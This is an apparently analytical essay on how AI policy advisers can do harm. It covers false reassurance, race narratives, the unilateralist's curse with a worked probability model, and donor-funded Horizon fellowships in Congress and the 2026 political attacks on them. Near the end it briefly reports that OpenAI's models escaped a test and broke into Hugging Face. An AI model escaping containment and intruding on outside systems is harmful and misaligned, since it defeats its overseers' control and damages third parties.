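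False reassurance can do harm even if the measure itself is harmless, because officials may drop stronger action they would otherwise have taken. Suppose a government requires AI companies to publish safety plans, but nobody checks whether they follow them. If ministers believe the problem is solved and drop a bill that would have sent in inspectors, the public is worse protected. If no such bill was ever likely, the plans are a small improvement. The adviser who negotiated the plans is badly placed to judge whether ministers were falsely reassured or whether the bill had a real chance, because she will want to think of the plans as an achievement.

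An adviser who suppresses a useful technology may never learn of the harm. The victims of a dangerous product that a government permitted can complain to the press and sue, while people who die for lack of a product it blocked won't know that a rule was involved. A cautious adviser therefore gets weaker feedback than a reckless one. But a rule that delays a technology by six months, or pushes developers towards a safer version, does much less harm than one that stops it, and the loss may be smaller still if another country supplies the product anyway.

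Declining to advise governments also carries risks. In 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), federal employees said they had seldom been responsible for anything remarkably good, and had more often helped by stopping policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours could not verify these accounts. If they are typical, someone who avoids government for fear of making mistakes also gives up the chance to prevent harm from other people's mistakes.

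### Politicisation and crowding out

An issue becomes politicised when people identify it with one party or camp and others reject it for that reason. This usually begins with who is giving the advice. When opponents of a movement learn that an adviser, or whoever pays her, belongs to it, they distrust her proposal too, and it loses votes it would otherwise have won. Politicisation does the most harm when a bill could have won support from both parties, because a bill that only one party would support has few such votes to lose.

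People who take up an issue early have the most influence over how others see it. Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer point out that if someone is the first to talk about AI safety, her reputation may become linked to the idea. Scandals can also damage an issue's reputation. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was making money to give it away as part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours calls FTX's collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area he was associated with. Those areas included AI safety, although the collapse had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

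It is less clear how much advisers are to blame for the politicisation of AI. The older party disputes and organised lobbying that Jacobson and her colleagues described would probably have politicised it however tactfully experts behaved. But voters did not clearly favour either party on the issue. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* cites a Washington Post poll in which 51 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, 19 per cent trusted the Democrats and 18 per cent the Republicans. AI can therefore still become a partisan issue among voters, and careless advisers could help make it one.

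Advice about future AI risks can crowd out present harms only if officials have limited attention and would otherwise have given it to those harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that regarding superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, the environment or corporate accountability. An essay in the magazine Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes governments for setting up taskforces on frontier AI while protections for workers and limits on surveillance depend on inadequate laws.

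Work on future risks doesn't always come at the expense of work on present harms, though attention in Congress is certainly limited. According to 80,000 Hours, child safety advocates, artists, state officials and AI safety groups together helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Each group would probably have been weaker alone. I expect crowding out to be worse inside a single office, where somebody has to choose what goes in the memo, than across politics as a whole.

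Advice can also displace better advice. 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian, so a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. The student seems to help, but the patient would have done better without him. An expert who becomes a senator's only contact on AI might do similar harm if she knows less than the person the senator would otherwise have called.

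### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules shift towards the interests of the industry they govern. It can happen even if the adviser isn't corrupt. If only the largest AI companies know how to test a frontier model, an honest official will ask them what a reasonable test looks like, and may copy an answer that suits their products and that smaller rivals can't afford. This form of capture can happen only if the official has nowhere else to get the information and the company's interests differ from the public's on that point.

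Alarming advice could increase AI companies' influence over policy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that when policy circles compare artificial general intelligence to nuclear weapons, the companies developing it come to look like strategic assets, which helps them shape policy and entrench their control. It is hard to tell whether a company has captured policy or agrees with it, because the company may support a safety rule to hurt competitors, to avoid a stricter rule, or because the rule is sensible.

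### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge considered the risks of an AI race and of merely talking about one. They feared that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

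Talk of a race could lead to a real one. Advisers tell their government that a rival is close to a decisive technology. The government speeds up its own programme and removes safeguards that would slow it down. The rival sees this, concludes that it is in a race, and does the same, which seems to prove the advisers right. The talk causes this harm only if the rival was not already racing and responds by speeding up too, rather than by negotiating or ignoring the speed-up.

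The evidence is better for the first half of this sequence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should give up regulation to stay ahead, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who contrasted winning the race through innovation with imposing burdensome European-style rules on developers. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material. These examples show that people use the argument, but they don't show that it changed their minds. A senator who dislikes regulation might have opposed it anyway and given a different reason.

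Officials don't always believe claims about an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Sources disagree on whether China was already racing. An article in Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. It also notes that the Chinese government hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. The article's author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent support for his view.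 *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) also rejects the idea that the US and China are in a race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. There is a little direct evidence of this pressure. The policy scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it describes the harm that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

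Advisers can also do harm by never mentioning China. If a rival really is racing, an adviser who plays it down leaves her government unprepared. A government that privately decides not to race also has to convince the other side, and the history of arms control includes many cases in which one side misread the other's intentions.

### The unilateralist's curse

When many people can each take an action alone, the action will happen too often, even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released some rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one misjudgment for rabbits to become the country's most reviled pest.

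In their model, an action has a true value V, which no one knows. Each person estimates it as V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person then acts only if her error is greater than 1, which has a probability of p = 0.16. The probability that at least one of N people acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50 per cent for four people and 82 per cent for ten.

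In the model, the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The highest of ten estimates is usually too high, even though no one is biased and the group's average is usually close to the truth. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value by the most.

The 82 per cent figure assumes that the ten people's errors are independent. AI policy advisers read many of the same papers, and some have the same funder or went through the same fellowship, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The table gives the chance that the harmful action goes ahead when the errors are independent and when their correlation is 0.5.

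| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of ten advisers | 82% | 54% |
| Ten advisers, using their average estimate | 0.1% | 9% |

Correlation between advisers' judgments weakens the curse, because ten people who think alike are less likely to include one extreme optimist. It also makes comparing notes much less effective. Ten independent advisers who compare notes almost never go ahead with the harmful action, but ten with similar training still do so about one time in eleven. A second opinion is therefore more useful from someone outside the adviser's own circle.

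### Where consent protects, and where it blocks

Most laws need the agreement of many people, so one overconfident adviser can't get a bad one passed alone. Suppose a bill needs approval from a committee, a full chamber and a governor, and each judges it independently with the same chance of error as the advisers above. A bill worth −1 would pass all three only 0.4 per cent of the time, but a bill worth +1 would fail 40 per cent of the time, because any of the three could block it by mistake. If ten people each had a veto, the good bill would fail 82 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

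For legislation, then, the bigger danger may be that good ideas fail. The original version of the curse applies better to what an adviser can do without anyone's permission, such as telling a senator that China is about to win, giving a journalist a frightening quote or publishing details that could help someone build a weapon. It also applies to some legislative drafting, because members often vote on bills they don't understand, and a clause deep in a long bill may pass all three stages without anyone judging it.

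Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions usually keep the problem under control. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He thinks the researcher should pass it on, because the later stages of drug testing exist to catch such dangers. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, for areas with little regulation and for new technologies, where no one has built the later stages yet. He thinks future AI falls under all three. Governments have since built some checks, including institutes that test AI models, so the exception for areas with little regulation applies somewhat less to AI today.

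Another objection is that the world needs more people who act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good this way, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that tribal loyalty and the punishment of dissent already hold most people back. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their advice might not have improved history on balance. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers would presumably have objected. But they suspect that people remember the successes of such people better than their failures, and a list of heroes doesn't show how often acting alone goes wrong.

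Their remedies let advisers keep their own opinions. Advisers can share their reasoning, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. They can also set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. If the true values of possible actions vary as widely as people's errors, two people who can each act alone should proceed only when they estimate the value to be above 0.54, and four people only when they estimate it to be above 1. Letting one person decide would also remove the bias towards action, even if that person were chosen for an arbitrary trait such as being the tallest, but people are unlikely to agree to that.

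### Candour and access

Advisers who believe that AI could kill everyone have to decide whether to say so. Many talk to officials about narrower risks, such as cyberattacks, and propose modest measures. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that this is a mistake, and that people should state their fears plainly and without embarrassment, as a sensible position. Mikhail Samin, another campaigner on AI risk, objects that quiet, softened advice misleads officials. A minister who hears only about modest risks will reasonably choose modest measures. She may also assume that the experts would have told her if they were really frightened, so the advice can falsely reassure her even if every sentence of it is true.

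The opposing worry is that blunt advocates lose access to policymakers, and make it harder for others to get access too. 80,000 Hours warns that lawmakers and their staff have so little time that one poorly run meeting might damage the access or credibility of other groups. For example, a staffer who decides that one visitor is a crank may refuse to meet others. But 80,000 Hours also says that an advocate who is too cautious can understate the seriousness of the issue, and that it is possible to talk about deadly risks while thinking carefully about how the audience will react.

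ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tested the blunt approach on a fairly large scale by telling politicians outright that AI could cause human extinction. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. By December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

This is good evidence that bluntness doesn't always make politicians stop listening. It is weaker evidence that bluntness works better than a softer message, because ControlAI had no comparison group of politicians who heard one, and the politicians who agreed to meet were probably more open to the message than those who didn't. Backing a statement also carries very little risk for a politician. Lawmakers could react differently in Washington, where the companies are and where a vote on AI might lose them donations.

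I think the two sides disagree more about tactics than about honesty. An adviser who starts with cyberattacks because the official sits on a cybersecurity committee is only choosing where to begin. But it is a problem if he asks what worries her most and she gives an answer she doesn't believe. If he later reads her real views online, he has a reason to distrust her and everyone who works with her, so hiding those views can also lead to lost access.

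### Honest brokers and covert advocates

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how anyone uses them. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, which narrows the official's choice. An honest broker sets out the range of options and what each would probably do, which widens that choice or at least makes it clearer.

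Pielke objected to experts who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. He had no objection to open advocacy, which is a normal part of democracy. On incident reporting for AI companies, for example, an honest broker would describe mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and no reporting. An open advocate would say she wants reporting to be mandatory. A covert advocate would say that the evidence leaves no alternative, even though her conclusion also depends on how she weighs safety against cost.

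A committee aide is unlikely to mislead the public by passing off advocacy as neutral advice, because everyone knows she works for a politician who takes sides. The risk is greater with a think tank researcher, or a fellow paid by an outside organisation, because officials may assume they are neutral. It is also greater when the facts are uncertain, as with AI systems nobody has built yet, because it is easier to present a preference as a finding.

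It is difficult for one person to be an honest broker. A two-page memo has space for perhaps four options, and choosing them is itself a form of influence. The Office of Technology Assessment came closer to being an honest broker, but critics still accused it of bias.

### Precautions

The simplest precaution is to drop any option that might do great harm and choose the best of the rest. 80,000 Hours defends this rule by arguing that anyone who expects large benefits to outweigh large harms is relying on an estimate that is probably wrong. The rule is less useful in government than it sounds, because voting for a bill and voting against it may both risk great harm.

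80,000 Hours also recommends training under experienced people, looking for the best arguments against one's plan, and avoiding steps that are hard to reverse. It urges advisers to be honest and very careful with confidential information, and warns that one person's misconduct can hurt everyone associated with her. Reversibility is the easiest of these to write into a policy. A drafter can give a rule an expiry date or let an agency update a threshold without an act of Congress, although this flexibility also makes it easier for opponents to weaken a good rule.

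The more specific advice on acting alone is that an adviser should run her plan past other informed people and abandon it if a significant minority think it would do significant harm. She can mostly ignore those who think it would merely be useless. In the model above, letting any three of ten people stop a plan would block a plan worth −1 almost every time, but would also block one worth +1 about 20 per cent of the time.

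Scientists have followed this kind of rule. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The people who could do the research belonged to one profession and largely knew how to reach each other. AI policy advisers work for rival parties, companies and governments, and many would see no reason to wait for the others.

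80,000 Hours expects the people who least need these warnings to take them most seriously. If cautious applicants stay away from government as a result, the jobs will go to people who worry less about making mistakes.

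## One donor network's fellows and think tanks, and the political attack on them

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the funder that later became Coefficient Giving, advertised paid fellowships for people who wanted to try working on AI or biotechnology policy in Washington. It described managing the long-term effects of these technologies as one of its top priorities, and said it expected US policy to shape them. Most fellows would be new to policy. They would train for a few weeks, find a congressional office, agency or think tank that would take them, and work there full time for six months or a year, with the possibility of a second term.

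Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the programme. He had helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank also funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting candidates at CSET who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy housed the fellowship for its first round. In 2022 the fellowship became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate organisation directed by Zwetsloot.

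### Who the fellows were and who paid them

The first group of 15 fellows cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy. That is about $191,000 each, including training and grants to some of their hosts. Only two worked in Congress, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Three joined federal agencies, and ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

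Host offices don't have to pay the fellows. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation (Bordelon, 2023), reports that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit cover the salary of someone who works in a federal agency or on Capitol Hill. The host decides whether to accept a fellow. Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot didn't want salaries high enough to attract people who would later refuse government pay.

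An office that takes a fellow gets a specialist for free, and more offices have wanted fellows than could get one. Open Philanthropy noted in its call that 100 offices had been interested in the 30 congressional fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in 2019, and that TechCongress had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. Without Horizon, then, many of these offices would probably have had nobody in the post, so a fellow could make a real difference, provided the office has her work on AI and doesn't just use her as extra staff.

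The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and was training another 35, its largest group so far, according to its job advertisement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

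Most fellows stay in the field. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished by then was still in policy or public service. Horizon has more recently advertised that "a large majority" are. But Zwetsloot selects people who are willing to live on public-sector pay, and some of them would have gone into government anyway. The fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, though Horizon had paid their salaries. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers.

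### The same donor's think tanks

The fellowships were a small part of what Moskovitz and Tuna spent on AI policy in Washington. The table lists grants from Open Philanthropy and from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | $55 million | Launching the think tank |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| Wilson Center | 2022 | $2.0 million | Teaching congressional staff and other policymakers about AI |
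| First group of fellows | 2022 | $2.9 million | Training and placement |
| RAND | 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Support for the organisation |

CSET received about three-quarters of this money, and the fellowships about a ninth. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on defence, also received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued that the government should license advanced AI. Unlike Horizon, the Wilson Center course, which Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* describes, taught staff who already had jobs in Congress.

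CSET told Bordelon that it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers concentrate on harms AI already causes. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions on policy. Even if all of this is true, a donor can have influence without dictating conclusions, by finding researchers who already consider a problem important and paying them to work on it full time.

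The bigger difficulty for a politician is telling how many of the opinions she hears are independent. In September 2023, CSET's executive director and a RAND researcher testified at the same Senate hearing about AI's long-term risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from the RAND researcher, among others, had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". An office could have heard both witnesses, read a CSET paper, asked its Horizon fellow for her opinion, and believed it had consulted four separate sources. But one donor had chosen to support them all, so their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, even if everyone involved was sincere.

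### The objections of 2023

Bordelon's article came out on 13 October 2023, the month after senators held a closed forum on AI with technology executives and researchers. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI.

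Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the network would steer lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as unfair treatment, misinformation and weaker privacy. She expected "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the emphasis on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on.

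Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and that its fellows disagreed about those risks. He told the Chronicle that some fellows worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it also funded many people who didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

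Zwetsloot's answer leaves out that a programme can recruit mostly people who worry about future AI without rejecting anyone who doesn't. The original call asked for people with an interest, experience or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that they need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon lets fellows and hosts choose the fellows' work, so these interests probably affect it.

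It is harder to tell whether present harms got less attention as a result. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories and research. Another fellow helped to run the federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. Rules about future catastrophes did not use up the one shot either, because Congress had still not passed a law overseeing AI models three years later, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Work on such rules may have taken up hearings and staff time that Raji would have spent on discrimination, but nobody has measured that.

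Raji also thought licensing would favour the largest companies, because only a few could cope with it. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not on start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Both could be right. If the rule has a high compute threshold, a small company is exempt while it stays small, but once it tries to catch up with OpenAI it needs a licence, and it has less money and fewer lawyers than OpenAI to get one. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Their disagreement makes it hard to see the proposal as something the donor's friends in industry had agreed on.

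### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and shouldn't draft bills or teach lawmakers about subjects from which the funder might gain. In his view the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules, and "that is a conflict of interest". A foundation, rather than the industry, was paying the fellows, but the two had close ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.

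Levine said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that anyone who suspected a profit motive was "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said Horizon didn't direct fellows to particular offices, and he told the Chronicle that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies.

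These answers address a charge of greed better than a charge of undue influence. A politician who accepts a free adviser may want to know if the donor favours stricter AI rules, even for unselfish reasons. Levine also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. But under its own call for applicants, a fellow could have a second term only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed.

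Stretton's rule would be hard to apply to Horizon alone. Zwetsloot and Levine both noted that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress, and almost anyone willing to fund AI fellows will have opinions about AI. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Open Philanthropy had already disclosed the names and hosts of its first 15 fellows, but voters can't tell from a bill's text who paid the people who drafted it.

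Zwetsloot would have preferred the government to employ such experts permanently, so that it didn't need fellowships. That would also address Stretton's objection, though Congress would have to fund the jobs.

### Criticism from the right

By 2025 conservatives were also criticising Horizon, over limits on chip exports. The conservative Washington Examiner pointed out that Horizon's own profiles of two fellows mentioned export controls. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had studied whether the controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. Many effective altruists want to limit China's access to advanced chips, so the Examiner saw the fellows as working on the movement's goals.

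The Examiner also wrote about the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. The bill would have amended the main export control law of 2018 to make sellers of the most advanced AI chips offer them to American customers before foreign ones. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellow's time there, the office also worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China.

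Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The fellow could have drafted all of it, corrected one definition or spent the year on something else. The bill's content doesn't show whether the fellow was involved either. National security hawks also support export controls, as the Examiner observes, so a Republican senator could easily have written such a bill without help from effective altruists.

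Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". Someone close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls, and a few had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Examiner repeated Stretton's complaint about industry staff in Congress, but the complaint fits this example badly, because limits on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales and Altman had argued that American companies weren't short of high-end chips.

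### Placement and influence

Reports about Horizon often go from describing where fellows work to claiming that they have changed policy. Bordelon documented salaries, host offices and grants under a headline about taking over Washington. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". She was summarising Bordelon's report, which did not identify any clause that a fellow had changed.

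Some evidence suggested that fellows were close to decisions. The original call said that congressional fellows would draft legislation and educate members, and photographs showed at least two of them inside the Senate's closed AI forum. But Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office didn't reply. Senators dislike admitting that people employed by others write their bills, so these answers are weak evidence either way.

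If Horizon's hosts are like those of the older fellowships, far more offices ask for a fellow than get one. A researcher could track whether members whose offices got a fellow sponsored different AI bills from members whose offices asked but didn't get one. Offices that get a fellow may have been keener on AI to begin with, so this comparison would provide weaker evidence than a lottery would give, but much stronger evidence than a list of placements.

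A remark from September 2026 suggests that the network's reach was modest. When an Anthropic researcher resigned that month with a public warning, Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". He was surely exaggerating, because many researchers had testified since 2023, but it is still an odd remark to make about a capital that a network of AI advisers had supposedly taken over three years before.

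### The campaign of September 2026

The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

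Donald Trump called the fears a hoax two days later, and his officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, said groups with ties to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

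The following week, a memo circulated in the White House. It was written by a Trump political adviser who didn't work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the network's builders, and also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly connecting them to Amodei.

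The Amodeis both say they are not effective altruists. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy, and the memo called such connections "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo's account of the memo mentions no Horizon fellows or think tanks. Their sources said Trump's allies saw Dario Amodei as an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on safety. Effective altruism was also easy to caricature. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left.

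Some Democrats joined the attacks. One donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are crazy and dangerous. An Economist leader, which ran in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, advised readers to take the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence, though it agreed with critics that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions. But attacks are weak evidence of influence if the attackers chose the target because it was unpopular.

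The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the accusation at greatest length. It claimed that effective altruists had orchestrated the whole alarm, from an open letter by AI company employees in July to Amodei's essay in September. Its evidence was mostly a list of people's employers, grants, marriages and accounts on the movement's online forum. It also noted that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his warning. The timing shows that Coxon had talked to a journalist in advance, as people who resign in public often do, but not that anyone coordinated the rest. A few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, so listing such ties would connect almost any two people in the field, whether or not they had planned anything together.

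### Whether the attacks damaged the cause

Lawmakers sought out people who warn about AI that autumn, which suggests that the association with effective altruism had not made AI safety untouchable. Nate Soares, who had long argued for telling officials plainly that AI could kill everyone, used to struggle to get their attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members turned up with questions such as "How much time do we have?" Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Soares's account and says that most, but not all, of the lawmakers who wanted such meetings were Democrats.

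Requests also came from senior figures. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). On 14 September, the day Trump made his hoax remark, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for the entire Senate. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included the president of METR, an AI testing group that the Stanford Review had listed as part of the conspiracy. One spectator, whose report Mowshowitz reprints, thought the hearing was extremely bipartisan and the senators were well informed.

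Not all Republicans in Congress followed the White House. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in the same week as the first attacks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. The day after Trump's post, three Republicans and seven Democrats sent House leaders a letter asking them to take up AI legislation immediately (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). In November, 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety that plans to have independent experts brief lawmakers. Seven of the founders were Republicans, which Smalley (2026) calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

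Voters don't seem to have sided with the White House either. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from after the campaign began, in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They judge that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks started. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, by a count from the pollster David Shor that Mowshowitz reproduces.

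None of this proves that the attacks were harmless. Lawmakers wanted briefings because AI models had hacked a company and a researcher had resigned with a warning that went viral. Both events would have frightened them whatever the White House said about effective altruism, and without the attacks, demand for briefings that autumn might have been even higher. Republicans held about half the seats in the House but made up only 27 per cent of the caucus's founders. The campaign may have scared off some who would otherwise have joined, or they may never have been interested, and the caucus's membership doesn't show which.

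Lawmakers who want a briefing also won't necessarily vote for a law. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race with China, and he sent the House home a day early for the midterm campaign. None of the House's AI bills was close to passing. The attacks could have contributed to that, but so could the calendar, the Speaker's views and divisions among the Democrats. Some Democrats wanted to ban superintelligence, while others wanted only mandatory reporting.

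The damage is more likely to be in the executive branch. A senator who distrusts the president's view of AI can hold his own hearing, but an official who works for the president can't easily do the same. Months before the memo, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird", one of them told Curi and Caputo. Someone with Open Philanthropy on her CV who applied for a post in the administration might well meet the same reaction, and the public would never hear about it.

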